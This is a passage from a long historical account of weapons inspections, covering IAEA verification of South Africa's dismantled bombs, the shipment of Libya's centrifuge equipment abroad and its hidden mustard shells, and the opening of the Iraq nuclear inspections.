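The inspectors suspected a weapons program soon after they arrived, because the declared stock included so much weapon-grade metal. They kept this to themselves, as IAEA rules required. Perricos was relieved when de Klerk announced the program in March 1993. SAFARI-1 could not have needed that much HEU, so the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself.

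A larger team that included weapons experts made three visits between April and August 1993. IAEA staff are not supposed to learn how to design a bomb from their work, so Kelley, the only employee with a nuclear weapon clearance from his own country, conducted the interviews that touched on design. He gave the Director General a summary without the details, so the IAEA had to rely on his judgement for much of what it knew about the weapons themselves.

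Circle's manufacturing records included a log book for each completed weapon that listed its parts and their identification numbers. Perricos spent about four days comparing the records, which were in Afrikaans, with help from a colleague who could read Dutch, a similar language. The inspectors checked the log books against workers' handwritten lists of the parts they had removed from the weapons, and checked both against the surviving pieces, and the numbers matched. They also audited the HEU that had passed between the AEC and Armscor, and concluded that all of it had come back.

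These records had gaps. Nobody had documented how workers took apart the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration test, or the experimental models. Nobody had recorded the natural and depleted uranium used in the program either, because both organizations had treated it as ordinary metal. More importantly, log books for the declared bombs could not rule out an undeclared one. The main evidence against another bomb was that the inspectors had found no sign of HEU beyond what South Africa had declared.

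The team visited every site it asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. These included a disused coal mine that once held the first device and an ammunition depot vault that the military had built for bombs but never used to store them.

The inspectors also asked South Africa to finish the destruction. They considered a part destroyed if nobody could recover its critical dimensions, recognize its function, or restore it faster or more cheaply than making a new one. Similarly, the two shafts at Vastrap had to become harder or more expensive to reopen than new ones would be to dig. Armscor filled them with sand and concrete in July 1993.

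### Questions the inspectors could not ask

South Africa set two limits in advance. The inspectors could not investigate foreign sources of equipment, materials or expertise, since the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking international sanctions. They also could not ask about the aircraft or missiles that would have carried the bombs, because the military wanted to protect its conventional capabilities. Kelley says that both sides largely kept to these limits, with a few lapses in private conversation. He also says that the limits did not generally prevent the team from doing its job.

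In 1992, the AEC withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers. This weakened the uranium-235 balance, because the inspectors had to rely on the AEC's own account of part of the feed. If South Africa had secretly imported low-enriched uranium and fed it into the Y Plant, it could have made more HEU than the balance implied. The inspectors tested samples for signs of such feed and found none.

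The balance did not cover South Africa's centrifuges, because they had contributed nothing to the declared HEU. The inspectors had seen the centrifuge laboratories at Pelindaba in 1992, including rotors, test stands and the hall for a planned chain of 48 machines. The AEC told them that it had abandoned the work in 1991 to concentrate on laser enrichment. The IAEA did not mention the centrifuges in its 1993 report.

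They mattered more for what South Africa or somebody else might do next. Kelley describes Somchem, the explosives plant, as a key supplier of centrifuge technology, but the IAEA's 1993 list of sites mentions only its early work on the bomb. Kelley also found that in 1993 Circle, the former bomb factory, was making magnets of a size and strength suitable for centrifuges, and Advena, its sister site, advertised such magnets in a sales brochure that year. He thinks this activity may have directly helped the A. Q. Khan network, which later supplied Libya. The ban on questions about foreign sources made it harder to find out whom the South African engineers had dealt with.

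### The lost files and the 2010 conclusion

The IAEA was determined to run the South African visits itself, after two years in which UNSCOM and the American government had largely directed its inspections in Iraq. It kept all the detailed notes, reports and photographs in its own safeguards department and gave member states only brief conclusions, so nobody else had a copy. When people looked for the files in 2004, they found almost nothing. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the next year before anyone could preserve them. Perricos says that his team's notes on the bomb parts went into a safe in the Director General's office and that he doesn't know what happened to them.

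The original South African records are gone too. Perricos recalls that the team had truckloads of the program's papers taken into the desert and burned, because anyone who kept them would be ready to build the bombs again. Burning them made it harder to rebuild the weapons, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the 1993 checks. For example, it may be impossible to confirm or refute Kelley's memory of whole weapons still in storage after 1991.

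Inspections continued after 1993. Inspectors visited the companies that had received Circle's equipment to make sure they used it only for peaceful work. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002. The IAEA first included the country in its broader conclusion, along with 57 other states, in its 2010 safeguards statement, almost two decades after the initial report.

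## How Libya's uranium enrichment program was shipped abroad

Libya ordered nearly all of its enrichment equipment from abroad, whereas South African engineers designed their own enrichment plant and ran it for fifteen years. When Libya gave up its program in December 2003, it had not enriched any uranium. Over the following months, American and British teams shipped the equipment out of the country, while IAEA inspectors listed and sealed it.

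### What Libya had bought

Libya first tried to build a centrifuge itself. A foreign expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never produced one that worked, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). A. Q. Khan offered to sell Libya the technology in January 1984, but the official who met him thought the country lacked the people and industry to use it. A 1991 deal brought some drawings and components before a UN embargo interrupted it, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya went back to Khan's network in 1995, and this time the deliveries continued.

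The network sold Libya two centrifuge models, which the IAEA calls the L-1 and the more advanced L-2. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled L-1 machines and components for another 200. Technicians began linking them into chains of 9, 19 and 64 machines in late 2000, but had completed none by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment to another site for secrecy. They had tested individual machines, but without uranium.

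Two sample L-2 machines arrived in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002, but the shipments never included the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) records that the L-2 parts were still in unopened boxes when inspectors examined them in January 2004.

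Libya also had trouble feeding the centrifuges, which run on uranium hexafluoride gas. It had plenty of uranium, having imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake (concentrated uranium ore) from Niger between 1978 and 1981, but it could not turn the yellowcake into the gas. In 1984 it had ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company. The plant came without assembly instructions or the equipment for the last step, making the hexafluoride. Libya assembled and tested the plant but never ran uranium through it.

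Libya also bought uranium hexafluoride gas from Khan's network. It asked for 20 tonnes and received about 2, which was less than it needed for one bomb. Those 2 tonnes contained about 1,350 kilograms of uranium, of which less than 10 kilograms was uranium-235. That is well under the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms, and an enrichment plant would have left some of the uranium-235 in its waste.

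In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya said it never acted on them or even checked whether they were any good. The IAEA called this "surprising" for a country putting so much effort into enrichment, but its inspectors found no sign of work on a weapon.

### Who was in charge of the removal

Libyan officials approached British and American intelligence about their weapons programs in March 2003. Paula DeSutter, the State Department official who coordinated the removal, told the US Senate that the American, British, German and Italian governments diverted the BBC China, a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, in October 2003 (*Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*, 2004). The seizure showed Libya how much the British and American governments knew, and it let their experts visit Libya's weapons sites that month and again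 in December. According to the Arms Control Association, a senior American intelligence official said at the time that the seizure had not triggered Libya's decision to give up the programs, because the talks were already under way.

Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its programs, and the next day it briefed Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General. He went to Tripoli within days and saw four sites, all nondescript buildings. The IAEA eventually listed twelve locations, including a machine shop for making centrifuges, the yellowcake store, several warehouses, a Soviet-built research reactor at Tajura and two sites that had housed centrifuge research.

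By then the United States and Britain had a long head start on the IAEA, and the three argued about who should run the dismantlement. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (2004) describes the dispute as one in a series that began with the prewar inspections in Iraq. They also disagreed about how close Libya was to a weapon. According to Fox News' *Teams Arrive in Libya to Dismantle WMDs*, the IAEA thought Libya was nowhere near one, while Washington and London said the program was further along than the agency realized.

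On 19 January 2004 ElBaradei met John Bolton, the American under secretary for arms control, and his British counterpart, William Ehrman, in Vienna. They agreed that the IAEA would handle verification and the two governments would handle logistics, according to an IAEA statement issued that day. By then, American and British officials had already settled a checklist of priority items with Libya in London on 8 January, and their teams had arrived in Libya the day before the Vienna meeting.

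The IAEA had the legal right to account for Libya's nuclear material, while the Americans had the aircraft and the secure storage. Kelley, one of the IAEA's two weapons inspectors in Libya, says that governments also wanted the inspections to look international and not like the work of one or two states hostile to Libya. The two sides handled the weapon documents together. The IAEA did not want to hold them because its security procedures were not good enough to protect them. Kelley and a French colleague had one day to study the documents before putting them under IAEA seal, and the Americans then flew them out. IAEA officials were present when the seal was broken in Washington a few weeks later, and the documents remain the agency's property.

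### What left the country

| Date in 2004 | Cargo | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Weapon documents | United States |
| 26 January | About 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of uranium hexafluoride, centrifuges, other equipment and documents | Knoxville, Tennessee |
| 6 March | Most of the remaining equipment, by sea | United States |
| March | More than 15 kilograms of fresh HEU reactor fuel | Russia |
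| April | Small uranium samples that Libya had irradiated in its reactor | United States |

An American C-17 cargo plane landed at a former American air base outside Tripoli on the evening of January 25 to collect the January shipment (Tobey 2014, *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*). The plane also took guidance sets from Libya's longest-range missiles, which could not be used without them. The US Department of Energy stored the nuclear cargo at its Oak Ridge site, near Knoxville.

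The flight carried the most sensitive items, but its cargo made up less than 5 percent by weight of what the United States was recovering, according to Abraham (2004) in *Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham*. This implies a total of more than 500 tonnes. A White House spokesman said that the ship that left in March carried 500 tons, according to Arab News (2004). DeSutter later said that over 1,000 metric tons of material were removed by sea. Her figure covers missiles and their launchers as well as nuclear equipment, which may explain the difference.

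The reactor fuel went back to Russia under a contract that Libya, Russia and the IAEA had signed in February. The reactor and the yellowcake stayed in Libya, and the United States began helping Libya convert the reactor to low-enriched fuel.

Because the equipment left Libya intact, inspectors could keep studying it. In its August 2004 follow-up report, the IAEA said it was analysing the full inventory in the United States to check whether Libya's declarations were complete and to trace the suppliers. But the inspectors now depended on the American government for access.

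### The container that arrived in March

In March 2004, three months after Libya's announcement, another container of L-2 parts arrived in the country. The authorities who searched the BBC China in October 2003 had missed it. Libya reported the arrival to the IAEA, and the container was shipped out like the rest.

Libya's disclosure of the container is some of the best evidence that it meant what it had said about its nuclear program. The governments that had seized the ship believed they had the cargo, so Libya might have been able to keep the container without anyone noticing. But it would have gained little by doing so, since the parts were useless without rotors, and investigators were already questioning the people who had sold the parts. If investigators had later found the shipping papers, Libya would have lost much of the goodwill it had just earned. Its honesty about these parts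 is therefore only modest evidence of how it would have behaved with something more valuable.

The container also shows the limits of intelligence, because four governments knew which ship to stop and had it in port but still missed part of the shipment.

Libyan officials also told the IAEA that some components they had ordered never arrived. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*, a State Department official said that the suppliers might have cheated Libya, the goods might have been returned to the sender, or someone else might have them. In another African country, Libyan engineers had also studied a full set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 centrifuges, but it was apparently never sent. The IAEA does not name the country, but South Africa is the only African country on its list of thirteen that the network had goods made in or shipped from.

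### How well Libya's account held up

Libya's first declaration, in December 2003, was a four-page timeline covering more than twenty years. The IAEA could check some of it by counting drums of yellowcake. There were 6,367 at Sabha, and workers spent months rearranging them so that inspectors could reach them all. The number matched the declaration. Inspectors then picked 160 drums at random to test for natural uranium and another 23 to weigh and sample. All of the weights and, later, the laboratory results also matched the declaration.

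Sampling 183 drums could reliably detect a large fraud but not a small one. If 100 of the drums had held something other than uranium, the chance of picking at least one of them would have been about 95 percent. If only 10 had, it would have been about 25 percent.

Inspectors found traces of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium on the floor and equipment of the centrifuge test area. The traces could have meant that Libya had enriched uranium in secret, but Libya said they had come in on foreign equipment. This was plausible, since at least one of the L-1 casings had been in use in the supplier's country until 1987. In May 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some centrifuge components to sample, and the results supported Libya's explanation.

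Libya's timeline was also incomplete. It dated the first dealings with Khan to 1995, and Libya described the 1984 offer and the 1991 deal only after members of his network told the IAEA in early 2007 about earlier contacts. Libya also hadn't mentioned two boxes of microfiches from the 1980s with designs for several nuclear facilities, including a small plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The numbering on the boxes suggested that others were missing. Crail, in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, points out that none of these omissions suggested an attempt to keep a weapons capability. However, they show that Libya's declaration remained incomplete for more than three years after it promised full openness.

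The IAEA's wording in 2008 reflects these limits. The agency called a Libyan statement "consistent" if it fitted all the information the agency had, and "not inconsistent" if the agency had too little information to confirm it but nothing credible against it. It judged Libya's account of its L-2 order and of the uranium traces "consistent", but judged Libya's account of the program as a whole, and its claim to have done no work on a weapon, only "not inconsistent". The agency nevertheless closed the issues it had raised and moved to routine inspections. By 2018, according to Kelley, it had drawn the broader conclusion for Libya.

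American officials had reached their verdict much sooner. In September 2004, DeSutter told Congress with "reasonable certainty" that Libya had eliminated its programs or set their elimination in place (House Committee on International Relations, *Disarmament of Libya's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004). She said that her teams had seen every site they asked to see and received nearly every document. Kelley, however, writes that the IAEA's weapons inspectors never got the political papers they requested, apparently because these could have exposed corrupt officials. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two teams made separate requests and Libya had more reason to please the U.S. government, which controlled American sanctions.

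### What nobody could settle

The centrifuge drawings were the hardest thing to account for. In January 2004 Libya handed over one drawing of each model and some other papers. It later produced two compact discs with complete sets of drawings and instructions for assembling and testing the machines, and said it had no more. Anyone could have copied the discs in minutes, and no search of the country could have ruled that out. Libya also said it had received the weapon documents only on paper, which the IAEA admitted was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove. By 2008 the agency had learned that members of the network held weapon-design information in electronic form, so the copy removed from Libya was not the only one.

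The origin of the uranium hexafluoride also remained in doubt. Intelligence officials told the Malaysian police that enriched material had come from Pakistan, but when the IAEA sampled the cylinders, it found only natural and depleted uranium. It compared the impurities with samples in its databases and found no match. Kelley states that the large cylinder was filled in North Korea with uranium from Pakistan. The IAEA could not confirm any origin, though by 2008 it had traced the cylinders' route. The origin matters because an unidentified supplier might sell again.

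At Libya's missile factories, Kelley and his colleague found furnaces that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium for a weapon. The IAEA briefly listed the factories for inspection, then dropped them because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley considers this a serious mistake because the inspectors gave up access they already had. In 2008, the agency judged that Libya's industry was not suited to making weapon components. If so, the furnaces alone would not have helped Libya much, but continued visits would have been an easy way to notice if that changed.

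Kelley also noticed that every site Libya declared to the two weapons inspectors was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli. No government had briefed the inspectors on where else to look, and they chose the sites together with the Libyan organization that had run the program.

### How long a rebuild would have taken

ElBaradei's often-quoted estimate that Libya was three to seven years from a weapon comes from a reporter's summary in CNN's *Libyan Weapons Secrets Revealed* (2003). In an interview transcript published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organization, he called it "very dangerous to estimate" and said only that his experts thought it was a question of years, not months. He was speaking after a three-day visit, before his inspectors had taken an inventory.

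Their findings make three years look too short. Libya would have had to obtain 10,000 sets of rotating parts, assemble the machines and get them to run together, when its technicians had only run them one at a time. It would also have needed far more uranium hexafluoride, and people who could design and build a weapon. Libyan engineers had trained abroad in skills such as welding and gas handling, but by Libya's account nobody had taught them to assemble or operate a centrifuge. Seven years seems more realistic, and even that assumes Khan's network would have kept delivering.

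The estimate describes how far Libya still had to go in 2003, before the removal set it back. If inspectors had demolished the buildings and left the crated equipment, Libya could probably have recovered within months, since it had moved both its centrifuge equipment and its conversion plant to new premises around Tripoli in 2002.

Replacing the centrifuges would have been the slowest part of restarting the program, and the time needed would have depended on whether anyone would sell them. Libya had previously taken a little over three years to get from the first L-2 samples to the stock of parts it had in December 2003, and more than eight years to get there from its 1995 decision to restart the program. Adding ElBaradei's three to seven years gives a crude estimate that Libya, with a willing seller, would have needed 6 to 15 years to get from a decision to restart to a bomb. That is far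 longer than the year or so that South Africa might have needed.

The only evidence of how Libya would have fared without a seller is its first attempt, in which about a decade of work with a foreign expert did not produce a working centrifuge. Any copies of the drawings would have helped a second attempt, but Libya had owned complete drawings before 2003 and still bought its centrifuges ready-made or in parts because it lacked the industry to make them. Exposing Khan's network therefore probably did more to make the dismantlement irreversible than removing any particular crate.

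That protection would have lasted only until Libya found another supplier. Libya still had nearly 1,600 tonnes of uranium in its yellowcake, and an unidentified foreign supplier had already sold it uranium hexafluoride. But a second program would also have had to buy its equipment abroad, where foreign intelligence services had detected the first.

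## Libya's hidden chemical shells and the fate of the bargain

Libya's promise of December 2003 also covered chemical weapons. The country had made mustard agent, a liquid that burns the skin and lungs, and had bombs designed to spread it. The nuclear equipment left Libya within months, but some of the chemicals stayed until 2016. The government also hid several hundred filled munitions until it fell.

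### What Libya declared in 2004

In early 2004 Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Members must declare all their chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then destroy them while inspectors watch. Libya started with its empty bombs. The OPCW's *Libya Completes the First Phase of Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2004) reports that between 27 February and 3 March, inspectors listed more than 3,300 of them one by one and bulldozers crushed them. The OPCW later put the number at 3,563.

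The full declaration followed on 5 March. It listed about 23 tonnes of mustard, a disused production plant, two storage sites and no filled munitions, according to OPCW's *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (2004). The OPCW later put the mustard at nearly 25 tonnes. Libya also declared 1,390 tonnes of precursors, the ingredients for chemical agents, according to *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, an article from the Indian defence institute IDSA. The chemical declaration filled 14 file cartons, Fox News' *Inspectors* reported at the time, whereas Libya's first nuclear declaration had been four pages long.

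The work then slowed. Libya destroyed 551 tonnes of precursors in 2005 but did not start destroying its mustard agent until October 2010. Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014) attributes the gap to the government's wait for foreign money, which never came. On 8 February 2011 a heating unit at the destruction plant broke down, and the war that soon followed prevented delivery of a replacement. By then Libya had destroyed 13.475 tonnes of mustard agent, or 54 percent of what it had declared, according to the OPCW (2012).

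### The shells

The revolt against Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler since 1969, began that month. On 5 March 2011 Jacob Sullivan, a State Department official, assured Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in an e-mail that Libya no longer had any filled chemical munitions ready for quick use. This matched Libya's declaration, but it was wrong. Later that year, rebels checking desert depots found artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

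The new authorities sent the OPCW two further declarations, in November 2011 and February 2012, and inspectors verified them in January and April 2012. The US State Department's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2019), available on Iran Watch, lists 517 artillery shells and 8 aerial bombs holding 1.3 tonnes of mustard. The Libya Herald also counts 45 tubes of mustard. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) puts the total in the munitions at 1.6 tonnes.

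| | Declared in 2004 | Added in 2011 and 2012 | All destroyed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard | Nearly 25 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes | May 2014 |
| Unfilled munitions and parts | 3,563 bombs | 207 items | 2014 |
| Precursors | About 1,400 tonnes | None | November 2017 |

The new declarations raised the mustard total to 26.3 tonnes, which lowered the share that Libya had destroyed before the war from 54 to 51 percent, although the amount destroyed had not changed. The accuracy of progress figures for a dismantlement depends on the accuracy of the declaration used to calculate them.

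In January 2012 an OPCW spokesman said the shells were not filled, according to the Associated Press' *Libya Had Undeclared Chemical Weapon Stockpile*, but the OPCW later described them as loaded. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) reports that Libya finished destroying the filled munitions on 26 January 2014. Destroying the hardened mustard residue in the storage containers took until May, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

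Gaddafi's government is unlikely to have simply forgotten more than 500 filled munitions, but its reasons for keeping them are unclear. In *Disarming Syria of Its Chemical Weapons*, Kallenborn and Zilinskas suggest that Gaddafi wanted them for use against the Toubou, a people in the southeast who had often fought his government. They base this on the shells' location, which they say was in the Toubou region. However, officials who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organization, placed the two sites in central Libya. In the Center's article, Donald Mahley, who had led the American effort to dismantle Libya's programs, said the shells might have been a reserve for an elite artillery brigade that one of Gaddafi's sons commanded.

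### Why inspectors had not found them

OPCW inspectors were in Libya regularly after 2004, but routine inspections under the treaty cover only sites that the member has declared. They can confirm that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete. The treaty's tool for checking completeness is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site at another member's request. No member had ever requested one. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) describes a rehearsal of a challenge inspection in Thailand, which ran from 27 October to 10 November 2011. Libya's new authorities first reported the hidden weapons on 1 November, during the rehearsal.

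A government willing to request such a visit would still have needed to know where to send the inspectors. The Americans had broader access than the OPCW because Libya had invited them in. Mahley said his teams "looked pretty carefully in 2004" and found no sign that Libya could make a chemical artillery shell. He may have been right, because the State Department believes Iran supplied the shells, already filled, in 1987, during Libya's war with Chad. An adviser to Iran's supreme leader called the accusation baseless in 2011, and Iran never answered the OPCW's request for information.

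If the shells were imported, inspectors could not have found them by reconstructing a plant's output, the method that had worked best in South Africa. Even perfect production records from Libya's chemical plant would not have covered shells that someone else had filled. Inspectors would have needed the supplier's records, a witness or a lucky search. Mahley pointed out that Libya was a large country with few whistleblowers, and that shells in ordinary storage would not have looked unusual.

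Foreign intelligence services might have found a witness, but they had turned their attention elsewhere. Kallenborn and Zilinskas quote an American commission's 2005 warning that the idea that "Libya is done" might leave analysts without the resources to follow later changes. The nuclear success may have contributed to this shift in attention, although Libya's openness about its centrifuges was little evidence of what was in its artillery depots.

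The hidden shells held about 6 percent of Libya's mustard agent, but they were the only part of the stock that an army could have fired immediately. The declared mustard was in bulk containers and the bombs for it were scrap, so Libya would have needed new munitions, and time to fill them, before it could use that mustard.

### What was left in the country during the war

When the fighting started in 2011, Libya still had about 11 tonnes of declared mustard and more than 800 tonnes of precursors at Ruwagha, a remote desert depot. The inspectors had left, but the United States and other countries watched the site with satellites and drones. When inspectors returned in November, they found that nobody had taken any of the declared stock.

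Libya finished destroying the bulk mustard in 2013, but the precursors remained while the country slid into a second civil war. In February 2016 Libya asked for help. The OPCW attributes the request to worsening security, the state of the storage tanks and the fear that terrorists might get the chemicals. A European Union document (2019) records that workers had to transfer the chemicals from 45 deteriorating tanks into new shipping containers. The UN Security Council endorsed the removal on 22 July. About 500 tonnes left Libya by sea in August and reached Germany on 8 September. Denmark led the operation, with support from eleven other countries. A specialist plant in Munster finished destroying the chemicals on 23 November 2017, more than 13 years after Libya had declared them.

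The final figures don't quite add up. In May 2013 the OPCW counted 556 tonnes of precursors destroyed and 846 tonnes remaining, or about 1,400 in total. Its closing account, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2018) forwarded to the Security Council, gives a total of 1,181 tonnes. The OPCW's Director-General announced that the entire declared stockpile had been destroyed, but did not explain the difference of about 220 tonnes. Some of the precursors may have leaked or evaporated from the bad tanks, or the early weights may have been rough estimates. Neither explanation would suggest wrongdoing, but readers can't tell from the account which is correct.

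Libya's yellowcake was still in the country too. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, told The Washington Times (2011) that there was so much of it that removing it would take a major operation. In March 2023 the IAEA told its member states that ten drums, containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium, were missing from a store in southern Libya that the government did not control. Inspectors had postponed a visit planned for 2022 because of the security situation. Within days, the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled the area, said they had found the drums a few kilometres away. The IAEA later accounted for most of the uranium.

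The loss posed little danger. The drums held roughly 18 kilograms of uranium-235, which is less than the IAEA's significant quantity even if a plant could have extracted all of it. Libya also no longer had the equipment to enrich any. If the centrifuges had stayed in Libya under IAEA seal, as South Africa's HEU did at Pelindaba, they would have been in warehouses around Tripoli during the war.

### What Libya got in return

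The UN had lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The weapons deal was therefore mainly about American sanctions, which had kept American oil companies out of the country. The United States lifted its travel ban in February 2004, allowed most trade in April, and ended its broader trade sanctions in September. The European Union dropped its arms embargo in October. British Prime Minister Tony Blair had already visited Gaddafi in March, and American companies won most of the oil exploration licences that Libya auctioned in January 2005. In 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

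Gaddafi thought this was too little. In a 2007 BBC interview he complained that Britain and the United States had not kept their promises, and that Iran and North Korea would not follow Libya's example because it had gone unrewarded. In November 2009 Libya refused to let an aircraft take away its last HEU, about 5 kilograms in used reactor fuel. According to leaked American embassy cables, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the ambassador that Libya was fed up with the slow pace of relations. The fuel left for Russia a month later. Libya had handed over nearly everything of value in the first few months, while the benefits arrived over several years, and the episode suggests it had little bargaining power left.

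In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorized military action to protect civilians. American, British and French forces began attacking on 19 March, and NATO took command at the end of the month. On 20 October, NATO aircraft struck a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing Sirte. Rebel fighters captured him, and he died in their custody.

### The "Libya model"

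On 22 March 2011, while Gaddafi was still alive, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to get Libya to disarm and had then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made a similar point that week when he mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West. After its nuclear test of January 2016, North Korea cited the fates of Gaddafi and Iraq's Saddam Hussein as reasons to keep its weapons.

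They argue that a government that ships its equipment abroad cannot quickly get it back, but the governments that reward it, or their successors, can change their policy at any time. The harder a dismantlement is to reverse, the worse this problem gets for the state that disarms. No treaty bound the United States or Britain to protect Gaddafi's rule, and in 2003 neither could have known that he would face an uprising eight years later.

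American and Israeli officials have used the same case as a model. John Bolton, who had helped negotiate the removal in 2004 and was now President Donald Trump's national security adviser, said in April 2018 that he had the "Libya model" in mind for North Korea, meaning early and complete removal. Trump took the phrase to mean the 2011 war and said that North Korea would probably suffer the same fate if it refused a deal. In April 2025, as the United States prepared for talks with Iran, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called for a Libya-style agreement in which Americans would blow up Iran's nuclear facilities and dismantle the equipment. Iran insisted on keeping the enrichment industry it had built itself. Two months later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

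The usual reply is that Libya had no working deterrent to give up, since it had never enriched any uranium. North Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, said much the same in May 2018, when he called it absurd to compare his country, which had nuclear weapons, with Libya, which had only been at an early stage of developing them.

This reply is mostly right, but it leaves out what Libya might have had by 2011. ElBaradei's range of three to seven years from December 2003 would have given Gaddafi a bomb between 2006 and 2010. But that range assumed Libya had a supplier, and investigators were already breaking up Khan's network. Gaddafi probably gave up a small chance of having a bomb by 2011, and in return he got about seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition. Libya's fate also can't be why North Korea built nuclear weapons, since North Korea had tested two before the 2011 war,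 though the war gave it another reason to keep them.

The chemical weapons that Gaddafi kept did not protect him either. NATO governments attacked even though they knew about the bulk mustard at Ruwagha. The filled shells could not deter those governments because they did not know the shells existed, and Gaddafi never used the shells against the rebels.

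## How inspectors destroyed Iraq's nuclear program

Resolution 687 gave Iraq fifteen days to list everything it had that could contribute to a nuclear weapon. On 18 April 1991 Iraq replied that it had nothing. The IAEA knew this was untrue because it had been checking the HEU fuel of Iraq's research reactors for years, so it asked for a new declaration. The second declaration, on 27 April, was a few paragraphs long. It covered the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, which the IAEA already inspected, and a plant at Al Qaim that extracted uranium from phosphate ore.

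*An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, reports that inspectors went on to uncover a secret weapons program that had cost more than three billion dollars. Dillon led the Action Team until 1999, and Baute succeeded him.

### What Iraq had built

Iraq's preferred way to enrich uranium was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). An EMIS machine turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a very large magnet. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve a little more sharply, so they can be collected separately. The United States used this method during the Second World War and dropped it once another method worked.

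Iraq was installing EMIS machines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a second plant at Ash Sharqat. Dillon and Baute calculate that the two plants together would have made about 20 kilograms of HEU a year, enough for one weapon. If Iraq had fed them low-enriched uranium, output could have more than tripled.

A separate group was working on gas centrifuges with foreign help, and by 1991 it had successfully run one machine. Al Atheer, where Iraq planned to develop and build the weapons themselves, was still under construction when the war began.

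| Site | Purpose | When Iraq admitted its role |
|---|---|---|
| Al Jesira | Preparing uranium for enrichment | July 1991 |
| Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat | EMIS enrichment | July 1991 |
| Al Furat | Making centrifuges | July 1991 |
| Al Qa Qaa | Explosives for the weapon | October 1991 |
| Al Atheer | Developing and building weapons | October 1991 |
| Rashdiya | Developing centrifuges | Partly in November 1992, fully in August 1995 |

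Iraq usually admitted something only after inspectors had found it. Al Furat was an exception. Kelley says that Iraq revealed it by accident and that Western intelligence had not known about it.

### How the program came to light

The first inspection team reached Tuwaitha in mid-May 1991 and found that bombs had hit every important building dead centre. Thorne, who led a later team, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the Iraqis had then removed the equipment, burned records, wrecked some buildings further and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had gone on there. The first team located most of the reactor fuel but could not prove that Iraq had a secret program. Its best clue came from Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. The site had a huge electricity supply and a large number of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which such a factory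 would need.

Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Experts who had worked on the American wartime machines studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be EMIS magnets, and the second inspection team spent late June trying to track them down. Guards kept the team out of one army camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone.

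The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp, near Falluja. While guards argued with them at the front gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with EMIS equipment. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

The Security Council set a deadline, and on 7 July Iraq declared its EMIS, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work. It also admitted that it had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium and had separated a few grams of plutonium. It still denied that any of this was for weapons.

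Foreign governments supplied most of the important leads. Kelley describes a briefing centre in Bahrain where Western intelligence officers prepared inspectors before they entered Iraq. Centrifuge experts arrived with the serial numbers of machines that European companies were known to have delivered. In January 1992, information from the German government led Iraq to admit that it had bought large quantities of centrifuge materials, and to declare 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1992), the steel was enough for several thousand centrifuge rotors.

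Some leads were worthless. French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a reactor supposedly under a housing complex, and found nothing. The inspectors' maps, drawn from American satellite pictures, also caused an unexpected problem, because they used arbitrary building numbers that the Iraqis adopted when they answered questions. When inspectors later obtained Iraqi documents that used the original numbers, Iraq refused to explain which building was which.

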